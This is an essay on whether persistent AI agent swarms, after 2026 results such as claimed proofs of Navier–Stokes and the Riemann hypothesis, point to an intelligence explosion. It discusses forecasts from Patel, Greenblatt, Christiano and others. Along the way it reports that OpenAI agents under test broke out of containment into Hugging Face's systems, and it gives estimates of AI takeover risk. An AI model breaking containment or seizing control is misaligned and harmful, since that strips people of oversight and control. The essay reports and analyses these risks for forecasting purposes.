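# Can persistent AI agents reach superintelligence by brute force? What their successes do and do not show about an intelligence explosion

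## What persistent agents have done, and what is said to follow

An AI agent is an AI model that works at a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser and adjusting its approach as results come in. In 2026 agents, and the people directing them, settled questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI announced on September 8 that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and the proof passed a formal check by computer. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, by the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), lists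 both that proof and AI systems' discovery of thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software.

People drew two very different conclusions. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) attributed the mathematical results to "incredible persistence" combined with a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. He argued that the same approach will work on AI research, and he now expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) looked at swarms, meaning many agents working on one problem in parallel. He concluded that extra agents mostly help by getting through more problems sooner, but that on harder problems the gain from adding agents shrinks very quickly and may stop altogether.

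The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, is closer to Patel in mood, but he argues from what sceptics themselves used to say. He recalls that twenty years ago even conservative colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium Prize problems, the set of famous questions that includes Navier–Stokes and Riemann. Both have now happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) recounts this incident and several others. Aaronson's point is a fair criticism of anyone who promised to reconsider at this moment and hasn't. It is weaker as evidence about what comes next, because the people who named those signs were guessing at what would precede superintelligence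 and could not know what methods AI would use to get there.

### How an agent works

A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model running in a loop. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a faulty program. The model writes an action, such as a command to open a file. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model then uses that result to produce another action, such as editing a line and running the program's tests. If two tests fail, the software adds the error messages to the input, and the model tries a different edit. The loop continues until the agent stops or somebody stops it.

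*Agentic persistence* is an agent's continued work on one task through many steps, failures and fresh attempts. The agent can fail many times, but it needs some way to tell when it has succeeded, which is why search and checkers matter.

*Search* means generating many candidate steps or answers and keeping those that pass a check. *Brute force* is search with little guidance about where to look, as when a thief tries every code on a bicycle lock. It is a poor description of what agents do, though critics often use it. A proof of 100 steps with 20 plausible moves at each step has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130, far more than any computer could try. The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages on the way to their proof, according to OpenAI figures quoted in Simon Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Even if each message held many steps, the agents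 could have tried only a tiny fraction of that many sequences. The model must have ruled out nearly all the possibilities before any checker saw a candidate. Much of the dispute depends on how much of an agent's success comes from that guidance and how much from the number of tries.

A *checker* is whatever tells a right answer from a wrong one. Lean, the language in which OpenAI checked its proof, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so an agent can fail ten thousand times and waste only computing time. Other checkers are less reliable. A suite of software tests covers only the cases somebody thought to include. A measured score, such as how fast a program runs, can improve for reasons nobody wanted. Human judges are slow and can be persuaded to accept wrong answers. Without any checker, there is no way to choose among the answers from a thousand attempts. Persistence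 therefore helps most where answers are easy to check and the checker is hard to fool, and proof is the extreme case.

### Superintelligence, and the form that persistence might deliver

*Superintelligence* is AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers often use a different standard without saying so. Patel's forecast for 2030 concerns AI "at least as good as the best human experts in every field", which is a lower standard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gives a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows development. That standard concerns power, and an AI with large gaps in its abilities might meet it.

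In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system "across many very general domains", according to the EA Forum's entry *Collective superintelligence*. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, explains this qualitative gap by comparing it to the one between humans and other animals: a quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, however long they take.

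Persistent agents already have some of the first two ingredients. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, by the economist Noah Smith (2026), quotes Patel's estimate that today's AI works about ten times as fast as a human, and a swarm is a collection of smaller intellects. Neither fact makes a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition, which requires strength in many very general domains, because a swarm that proves one theorem has shown strength in only one domain.

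The collective form also has limits. *Superintelligence 5* points out that it works only on tasks that divide into parts, that communication between the parts adds overhead, and that it cannot make any single part faster. A person who searched the internet for a fact at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side might find it only a bit sooner than one. The same guide notes that groups often bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, which partly offsets these limits. But variety isn't unique to groups, since a single fast mind could also try different approaches one after another.

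One reader of the guide objected that, by his count, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much. He concluded that adding researchers had barely increased the overall rate of advances. Another reader replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. The figures fit that explanation, but they also fit poor organisation among scientists. Swarms of agents that share results instantly might avoid the organisational problem, but a shortage of easy discoveries would slow agents as well as people.

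Quality is the form that matters most to the argument, and the hardest to reach through repeated attempts. Bostrom answers that the forms differ in *direct reach*, the tasks each is immediately good at, but share the same *indirect reach*, since any of them could in time build the technology for the others. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) called this "an odd conclusion" and singled out greatly speeded-up intelligence as the doubtful case. His doubt is reasonable, because a fast but mediocre inventor would run through his ideas sooner, but those ideas may not include a way to make a better inventor. Patel's position needs Bostrom to be right, at least about AI. Persistence doesn't itself have to be a higher kind of intelligence if enough fast, tireless research can find the training method that produces it.

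### From Good's argument to the present one

The mathematician Irving John Good gave the classic version of that idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. In the passage that Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes at length, he added that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

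Good's reasoning implies that each machine can design a better one, but not how much better or after how much work. If every generation gained half as much as the one before, the gains would run 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and their total would never exceed 2, so improvement could continue forever without an explosion. *Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round. An *intelligence explosion* is recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps accelerating. Naam uses this distinction to argue that even AI that did all of its own research and coding would not be guaranteed to explode.

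Good also began with a machine that already surpasses everyone at everything. The argument people have about agents in 2026 starts much lower down and has to climb:

1. Agents solve very hard tasks by persisting.
2. So they have general ability.
3. So they can do AI research.
4. So that research feeds back into better AI strongly enough to keep progress accelerating.
5. So superintelligence is near.

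Hardly anyone in the debate now denies that agents solve very hard tasks, but it is less certain that they do so by persisting. Smith, introducing Naam's article on his blog, wrote that the underlying models keep improving at an impressive rate "swarm or no swarm". If better models account for most of the success, the proofs are weaker evidence of what persistence can do, and a proof that persistence has limits would be less reassuring.

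The oldest objection is to step 2, the move to general ability. General intelligence here means the ability to learn and do well across most cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Ruthenis (2025) argued in *A Bear Case* that language models do well on problems that resemble their training data, or when people work to make the output useful, and that they lose their way over long chains of inference. He also expected capabilities to level off soon. The proofs of 2026 contradict that forecast and are hard to reconcile with his claim about long chains. They do not refute his distinction between familiar and unfamiliar problems, because a famous conjecture comes with a large literature and an exact statement of what would count as success.

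Patel (2026), the most prominent recent convert to the "near" reading, doesn't defend step 2. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he calls GPT-6 a "narrow intelligence" that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. He thinks current AI is worse than people at almost everything. He goes straight from step 1 to step 3, arguing that AI only needs to be good at AI research, and that this research will then produce general ability. Objections that agents lack common sense or can't hold down an ordinary office job mostly don't apply to this version of the argument.

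It does need AI research to resemble mathematics. Patel says the field does resemble it, because it has many measurable targets, such as how well a model predicts text that its developers held back from training. Cindy Wu, a critic, answered that most of the work is choosing a measure that rewards real progress and that a model cannot game. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts much of Patel's argument but draws a weaker conclusion. He expects models to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering behind large training runs, which will make experiments much easier to do, but he doesn't expect this to make the models "dramatically different in nature". He thinks agents will take over much of the labour in step 3, and good ideas will become scarcer and more valuable than good execution.

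Naam focuses his criticism on step 4, the feedback. He argues that improving AI meets diminishing returns at every stage, and he tentatively estimates that the present loop has roughly a fifth to a tenth of the strength it would need to sustain itself. But there is evidence that AI is already speeding up this work. The evaluation organisation METR spent three months inside Anthropic and attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to the company's own use of AI. Patel cites this finding near the start of his case. Both claims can be true, because a tool can double the pace of research and the pace can then settle at the new level. The speed-up METR found is therefore necessary for an explosion but not sufficient.

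### Ever, soon, and by explosion

Step 5 combines claims that need different evidence. The most modest is that search could *ever* produce superintelligence. With unlimited computing power and a perfect test for intelligence, even blind search through all possible programs would find a superintelligent one, if any exists. Nobody has either, so the more interesting question is whether guided search could do it at an affordable cost. Williams, who counts himself a sceptic, holds that responsible scepticism cannot rest on the idea that human abilities depend on some mysterious mechanism machines could never replicate. He thereby concedes a great deal about machines in general, but leaves open whether today's agents could reach superintelligence by trying repeatedly.

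The claim that search will do so *soon* is about rates and costs, and a single success, however impressive, is little evidence about either. Williams thinks the strongest sceptical arguments concern this kind of question. They show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence patchier and the effects on the world more gradual than enthusiasts expect. They don't challenge the expected direction of progress.

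An intelligence explosion requires feedback, in which each AI system helps make the next one better. The famous proofs provide almost no evidence about this, because solving Navier–Stokes did not in itself make the next model better at solving problems. Superintelligence could also arrive without an explosion, through steady improvement driven by more computing power and money. Smith now doubts that people worried about AI safety should be discussing the explosion at all.

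People combine these views in ways that the labels "believer" and "sceptic" do not describe. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis doubts that language models will reach general intelligence but predicts that once some other system does, everyone will by default be dead within a year. The researcher Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the two men agreed that this difference was not huge and that the world needs a plan whichever estimate is right.

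## The case that the demonstrations are evidence of near superintelligence

In November 2026 several people who already took an intelligence explosion seriously moved their forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows the work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given this an even chance of happening before 2029.

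Christiano's change of mind is more striking. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he had long believed AI would take off relatively gradually. In November, at the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, he said he saw a high risk of AI taking over by about 2029. He also saw meaningful risk in the next six to twelve months, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). Takeover, meaning that AI systems seize control from people, is a different event from the arrival of superintelligence, but he links the two. A few days later, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the interview in which he gave his 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence, he put the takeover risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but stressed that he spoke as a private citizen. He cited METR's study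 of Anthropic and hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month as reasons for his change of mind, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

METR's study shifted the views of nearly everyone in this group. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, judges that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its own safety policy calls "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In its filing to go public, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra adds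 that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought is more cautious. He and Daniel Eth argued in 2025 that AI which automates AI research might set off an intelligence explosion through better software, without more chips. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he treats the study as a strong reason to expect full automation sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an explosion afterwards, which he calls "far from inevitable".

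These forecasts are less independent than they look, because they rely heavily on one estimate about one company, and that estimate has another possible explanation. In a comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), written after METR's study came out, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also roughly doubled their rate of improvement in 2024, when agents were too weak to have caused the change. The company introduced reasoning models that year, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic may have made the same one-time gain a year later. If so, the November forecasts lose much of their support, and the case for near superintelligence depends more on what the demonstrations themselves show about the models.

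### One model, many fields

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second, but it could only play chess. Today's agents run on general-purpose models, and the models that prove theorems also write software and find security holes. A program built to search for proofs couldn't do those other tasks. However much repeated attempts contribute to the agents' successes, something in the underlying model must carry over from field to field.

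Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks much of AI's progress carries over to other kinds of task. In *Ryan Greenblatt* (Patel, 2026), a podcast debate with Patel, he says it is hard to find any intellectual task on which AI isn't improving at all. Even on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically, such as writing essays, he sees a large improvement from GPT-4 to Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models. In his experience, the models do not behave like savants. He thinks they can already match a mediocre machine learning researcher, though he adds that mediocre researchers aren't much help.

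The agents' successes span several fields, but progress has been uneven. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who expects no massive disruption of other professions by 2028, describes the past year's progress in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity as incredible. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026), he observes that lawyers, architects and salespeople use the same models but have seen nothing similar in their work. In programming, mathematics and cybersecurity, a computer can often check whether an attempt succeeded. The variety of successes rules out the comparison with Deep Blue, but a model that is strong mainly where such checks exist would also produce that variety.

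### Search, learning and the Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave the general form of the next argument in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that, over seventy years, AI researchers had repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This was satisfying and helped at first, but in the long run it lost to general methods that could use more computation as it became cheaper. In chess, deep search beat programs built around human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and much the same happened in computer vision. Sutton named two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation, *search* and *learning*.

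AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, combines the two. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from nothing but the rules, by repeating a cycle:

1. A neural network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability p for each legal move, which amounts to a guess at the good moves, and a number v, its estimate of who will win.
2. A search uses those guesses to decide which continuations deserve a look. It explores several hundred of them and ends with a revised set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than p because the search has looked ahead.
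3. The program picks a move using π, and plays on against itself until the game ends with a result z: win, draw or loss.
4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves towards π and v moves towards z. In symbols, it reduces (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small term that keeps the network simple.
5. The improved network guides the next round of searches.

The fourth step matters most here because it trains the network to choose, without searching, the better move that the search found. The next search then starts from a stronger network. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero, an immediate predecessor that played only Go, at 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without, a gap at which the weaker player almost never wins. But even the network alone was close to the level of the program that had beaten a European champion two years earlier. The network's guidance also let AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then one of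 the strongest chess programs, while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second.

AI companies train language models in a similar way. A model makes many attempts at a problem that has a checker, and training strengthens what it did in the attempts that passed. Greenblatt expects companies to do this with research too. When an agent finds a training method that works, the company can turn the episode into a practice task for the agent's successors. This is a good answer to the complaint that agents are "only" searching, because a success that took a thousand attempts this year can help train a model that needs ten next year.

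AlphaGo Zero is also evidence about speed. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) use it to argue that AI has no reason to stop at the human level. They write that within about a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest.

Sutton does not draw the conclusion that others draw from his essay. He told Patel in 2025 that he thought language models were a dead end because they learn from what people have written and not from their own experience. Developers also keep bringing human knowledge back in through the training data. Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* applies the Bitter Lesson to robots, but its history of language models describes a lot of careful data curation. In one case, removing repeated passages and other junk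 cut a scrape of the web from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes.

Patel pressed Greenblatt on this. AI companies buy huge amounts of expert judgement as worked examples and practice tasks, and he cited a report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, a company in that business. Greenblatt replied that companies spend perhaps ten or twenty times as much on computing power as on data. Patel answered that oil is only about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. Patel is right that a small share of spending can be indispensable. Greenblatt's better reply was that practice tasks have improved mainly because researchers know which ones to build and because AI now does much of the building. If that is true, the companies should need human experts less as the models improve.

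### A perfect checker and a closed game

The obvious objection is that Go and chess have three features that suit this method and that few other human activities combine. The rules are completely known, so a program can simulate the game perfectly. Each game ends with an indisputable result. The program can also play millions of games at almost no cost beyond electricity.

Most people who expect superintelligence soon accept this description of games. They reply that AI research is more like a game than it looks, and that it is the only field where their argument needs the resemblance to hold. Greenblatt describes practice tasks that fit in a small, sealed computing environment. In one, an agent gets eight high-end chips and has to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible, and it can change any part of the design. In another, a researcher plants a subtle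 bug in a training program and rewards the agent for finding it. Companies can produce many such tasks and grade them automatically.

He thinks this work suits agents better than mathematics does in some ways. Someone trying to train a model twice as fast can see when they are halfway there, while a mathematician often can't tell whether a proof is close. Improvements also tend to compound. Ten gains of 7% together nearly double the speed, and none of them needs to be brilliant.

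Patel objected that agents have solved stated problems but have not founded anything like group theory, and that AI research sometimes needs ideas of that kind too. His example was *scaling laws*, the regular relation between a model's performance and its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Greenblatt called machine learning a "shallow" field, saying that anybody can explain scaling laws quickly, whereas the deepest ideas in mathematics take a long time to understand. He thinks that past breakthroughs were often held up more by the need for bug-free code and well-chosen settings than by a lack of insight, and that researchers could probably have got interesting results from an early form of reasoning training on GPT-3, a 2020 model. Patel replied that the shallow ideas may have run out by 2030. Greenblatt conceded that this could be right, though he expects steady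 experiment to keep producing advances.

He also concedes that the resemblance to a game is weakest for the largest training runs, because a company gets only a few tries at them and deciding what goes into them is hard to practise. He suggests that companies can study smaller versions first, and he thinks they already train somewhat smaller models than they could in order to get more rounds. As evidence, he cites the price of the models' output, which has risen less since GPT-4 than one might expect if companies had simply kept making models bigger. This evidence is weak because, as he says, some of the big runs went badly.

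Whether AI skills would transfer to work outside AI research is a harder problem. Lee borrows the term *sim-to-real gap* from robotics, where a skill learned in simulation may fail on a real machine. The company Figure used simulation to train a robot to walk, and the skill transferred with no changes, but the approach works less well for many other tasks. Lee thinks office work has the same gap. Greenblatt's answer is to train AIs to learn on the job. He argues that an AI that has practised adapting to thousands of unfamiliar environments could join the chipmaker TSMC and pick up the work as it went, even if it had never seen a chip factory in training. According to Patel, Christiano similarly thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave people little chance of competing with it or controlling it.

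Greenblatt and Patel did not settle how far such training carries over, and Patel called it an empirical question. The reply to the objection is therefore strong for routine AI research and more speculative for work further removed from it. AlphaZero is evidence that AI can improve where success is measurable, but it provides no evidence about whether such training carries over, because it only played board games.

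### What Greenblatt concedes

Greenblatt makes the case while accepting much of what sceptics say about today's models. He borrows psychology's distinction between *crystallized intelligence*, which is knowledge and practised method, and *fluid intelligence*, which is the ability to work out something unfamiliar. A doctor recognising a common illness uses crystallized intelligence. Greenblatt thinks current models have a great deal of crystallized intelligence and much less fluid intelligence, and make up the difference with very broad knowledge and rules of thumb that are mostly specific to particular fields.

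He thinks this is why people overrate them. In humans the two kinds of ability go together, because time and memory are limited and someone who knows a vast amount has usually learned quickly. A model can train for far longer than a human life and seems able to memorise far more, so its knowledge is a poor guide to how well it learns. He also thinks models are relatively better at adapting within a task than at learning over a long period. In his example, an agent that spends an hour on a large body of software it has never seen may understand it as well as a programmer would after a few weeks. Its understanding then levels off, and it does not catch up with someone who has worked on the code for two years.

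Greenblatt thinks AI will probably automate AI research fully within about five and a half years, with a 25% chance that it takes less than two and a half, although his premises might suggest a longer forecast. Companies will train the models heavily for that work, and he expects the models' fluid ability to have grown by then, though it may still lag behind their knowledge. He expects AI to exceed people at everything, including fluid intelligence, between three months and four years after AI research is fully automated.

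This argument seems circular, because if inventing fluid intelligence takes fluid intelligence, models that lack it can't invent it. Greenblatt denies that it takes very much. He expects the automated researchers to learn about as well over a few months as somewhat weaker human scientists do. He also thinks that a lot more research of the present kind would probably produce it. He attributes roughly half of his confidence to the trend towards automating AI research, a quarter to the belief that large numbers of such researchers would find a way, and a quarter to the trend in fluid ability itself.

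That breakdown helps a critic because the quarter that rests on large numbers of researchers finding a way is a judgement about how research works, and the mathematical proofs are only indirect evidence for it. A reader who thinks better learning needs a rare idea can accept Greenblatt's account of the models, and even his forecast for automating present-day research, and still doubt what he predicts will follow.

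On the podcast, before METR's November study, Greenblatt gave median dates of about 2030 or 2031 for full automation and 2033 for AI that beats every human at any job. He also said that the second would probably follow the first within a year. These estimates are compatible because a modest chance of a long delay can push back the second median. Suppose three futures are equally likely. Full automation comes in 2028, 2031 or 2036, and the second milestone follows in 2033, 2032 or 2037 respectively. The delay is five years in the first future and one year in the other two, but the median dates are 2031 and 2033, two years apart.

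### Speed, numbers and research alone

Greenblatt gives a more concrete version of Bostrom's claim that fast or numerous minds could in time build cleverer ones. He expects full automation to bring about four or five years of AI progress in a single year. Five years is nearly the time between GPT-3 and Mythos 5, and he estimates that Mythos used more than a thousand times as much computing power as GPT-3. No company can build a thousand times as many chips in a year, so better methods would have to make up the difference. He estimates that this would take about eight years' worth of improvement in methods. To check whether better methods can replace that much computing power, he estimates that a company using today's methods could train a model somewhat better than GPT-4 with only the computing power used for GPT-3.

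He calls this "a huge amount of diminishing returns" to overcome, and the forecast is a median expectation, so progress could be slower or faster. But it requires only very many AI researchers that are about as good as the best human researchers and work much faster. At no step does it require a single AI with a deeper kind of mind than those humans have.

Greenblatt then argues that the world would change radically even if the resulting AI stayed poor at politics or business. If it excelled at designing chips, robots and factories, it could expand its own computing capacity, and people would struggle to follow what it was doing. Patel compared such an AI to a visitor to the eighteenth century who could immediately build steamships, telegraphs and machine guns, and who would not need to be good at persuading Parliament.

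The comparison is fair, but it supports a different conclusion. AI like that would not be superintelligent, because people would still outperform it in some important fields. Somebody worried about safety or power may not care about the difference, but it matters a lot for forecasting, because agents could transform engineering without becoming superintelligent.

### Predictions that failed

The case also rests on sceptics' record of being wrong. Williams thinks a responsible sceptic should now drop several claims, including that language models are "stochastic parrots" stitching together phrases, that they can't do things they plainly can, and that the underlying technique was about to "hit a wall". In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who have proven records of prediction, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.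 It did so in July 2025. A scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026 has held up surprisingly well, and the length of the software tasks that agents can complete has kept growing quickly.

This record deserves some weight. A forecaster who had given the Olympiad result 23% would have assigned it ten times the probability that the superforecasters did, so by Bayes' rule our trust in him relative to them should rise by the same factor. The shift should be largest for questions similar to the Olympiad one, such as how soon AI will pass a stated test. An Olympiad medal is weaker evidence about whether a company could do without its human researchers, and weaker still about whether the AI that replaced them would keep accelerating progress.

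The failed claims were also mostly about what models would never do, or would not do soon, so one success was enough to refute them. Proving a single theorem, even a famous one, would not refute the claim that progress will be slower and patchier than Kokotajlo expects. But sceptics who make that claim should explain why they expect progress to slow, since many people who predicted a slowdown over the past few years were wrong.

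## The case that persistence is not general intelligence

Some sceptics can accept all of the agents' successes and still dispute what those successes measure. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, gave them their main argument in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Researchers usually compared machines with people by their skill at particular tasks, such as board games. Chollet objected that developers can reach almost any level of skill by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or training data, so a high score is little evidence of how well the system would handle something new. He proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

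For a given level of skill, his measure is roughly the average, over a wide range of tasks, of this ratio:

*difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)*

The difficulty is high when a task differs a lot from anything the system has met. Suppose two programs learn an unfamiliar card game, Program A from 100 practice games and Program B from a million, and each then wins 80 of 100 test games. If neither knew anything relevant beforehand and the test was equally hard for both, A scores 10,000 times as high as B on Chollet's measure. But if A's designers had built in card knowledge worth 999,900 games of practice, the two programs would tie.

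Without that head start, the difference between them shows when the rules change. Suppose each program then needs a tenth of its original practice to recover, which is 10 games for A and 100,000 for B. If B has to practice against people, who might agree to 50 games, it will never catch up. If the game runs on a computer, B can play all 100,000 games overnight, and its owner may never notice that B learns slowly.

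DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II, is a real example of B. After learning from records of human games, it played the equivalent of about 60,000 years against itself. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have about 23 years of practice, and AlphaStar had more than 2,500 times that.

ARC Prize, an organisation that runs tests based on Chollet's ideas, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can match human learning efficiency. Today's agents do badly by that standard. They may do even worse than Chollet's formula suggests, because it has no term for computation, so failing ten thousand times before succeeding doesn't lower an agent's score. But his reasoning easily extends to retries, since developers can buy computation too.

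Still, no training set contained a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, so the agents can't have memorised one. They had been trained on an enormous amount of related mathematics, though, and nobody can tell from the finished proof how much that helped. One participant in an online discussion of the 2026 proofs proposed a cleaner test. A company would remove everything about a deep subject, such as general relativity, from a model's training data, give the trained model one textbook on the subject, and then set it research tasks fit for a competent graduate assistant. He expected language models to fail. Nobody can run this test on existing commercial models, because they have all been trained on material about relativity.

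Chollet's definition of intelligence is also open to question. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that what we ordinarily call intelligence is just efficient learning, though he accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. That seems right, since a surgeon who took thirty years to master the job is still the one we want operating. Chollet's measure is most useful for predicting how a machine will do when the work changes and practice is scarce, and much less useful when the machine can practise easily.

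### Ruthenis's predictions, twenty months on

In March 2025, Ruthenis turned a similar doubt into forecasts in *A Bear Case*. He pictured a language model's competence as scattered patches, each covering a problem whose solution appears in its training data and the problems closest to it. He thought a model might do one task well and fail at another so similar that anyone who could do the first could do the second.

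Several of Ruthenis's predictions have failed. He wrote that software agents break down once a codebase becomes complex enough. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes agents doing very large software jobs when the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. It forecasts that by the end of 2026 agents will succeed half the time on jobs of this kind that would take a person years or even decades, but 90% of the time only on those that would take hours or days. His complaint that agents are unreliable has therefore held up better than his claim that they can't handle complexity.

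Ruthenis also expected reports of AI innovating on its own to turn out misleading or cherry-picked. The computer-checked proofs contradict that, at least in mathematics. He expected GPT-5 and GPT-6 to bring "nothing paradigm-shifting", but even Patel's "narrow" GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems. Ruthenis was mainly predicting what larger training runs would achieve, and OpenAI has also relied on reinforcement learning, so his claim about size may still be right, but anyone who relied on his broader prediction would have been badly surprised.

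Ruthenis thought that rival views would lose most of their plausibility by the end of 2025. Instead Cole Wyeth, the researcher whose picture of scattered points he had adapted, changed sides. In early 2026 Wyeth conceded a bet to Kokotajlo after seeing a score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and wrote that he now considered very short timelines more likely than not, though he still saw no very convincing original insights from language models. Some forecasters who weren't sceptics also guessed too low. According to *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a review by the blog Planned Obsolescence of its own January forecasts, the blog's forecast for time horizons on software tasks already looked too conservative by early March.

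The prediction that has held up best is that reinforcement learning would not "meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". Lee's observation about lawyers and architects supports it, but Greenblatt's observation about essays counts against it. Experiments on transfer are better evidence than either man's impressions. Ruthenis's largest claim, that language models will still be tools rather than general intelligences in the 2030s, remains untested.

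Ruthenis had written that if AI solved mathematics, he wouldn't know how to estimate the consequences, and the rest of his predictions might fail. He mostly withdrew that exception in a later essay, *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers my current ai progress models*. He argued that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once and have to invent something when their knowledge runs out, while a model can keep track of far more and can often recall an obscure theorem that solves the problem. He therefore thought models might do a decade of a mathematician's work in hours without being able to invent something like information theory.

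Ruthenis deserves credit for writing this before the Riemann proof, when models were only starting to help with research mathematics. Had he written it afterward, it would look like an excuse. But it also means that no proof, however spectacular, can be strong evidence against his view. In the same essay, he put about 80% on outcomes in which language models either can't automate research on themselves or do so with disappointing results. He put 5% on language models automating that research and becoming enormously capable while still lacking general intelligence. He thought such a system might be able to kill everyone, because defeating humanity may not require any new ideas. Chollet's standard is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous an AI is, even if Ruthenis is right about everything else.

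By late 2026 Ruthenis was putting more weight on the ability to stay on course. Someone had pointed out that successive models were improving at Pokémon, apparently without training on it. He answered that the game makes staying on course much easier, because its subtasks are fixed and its structure stops a player from wandering off. In a really hard, long task, he thought, the agent would have to devise the subtasks itself and notice when it had drifted. Another participant cited the Navier–Stokes agents, thousands of which had to coordinate. A proof checker helps there, since an intermediate result stays proved once it passes the check. But the agents and whoever directed them still had to work out which intermediate results were worth proving, which makes the proof fairly good evidence against Ruthenis on this point.

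### Guided search and new concepts

A language model can clearly make a search better. In 2025, the AI safety researchers Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen disagreed about how close this brings it to producing new concepts of the kind that open up a field for other people to search.

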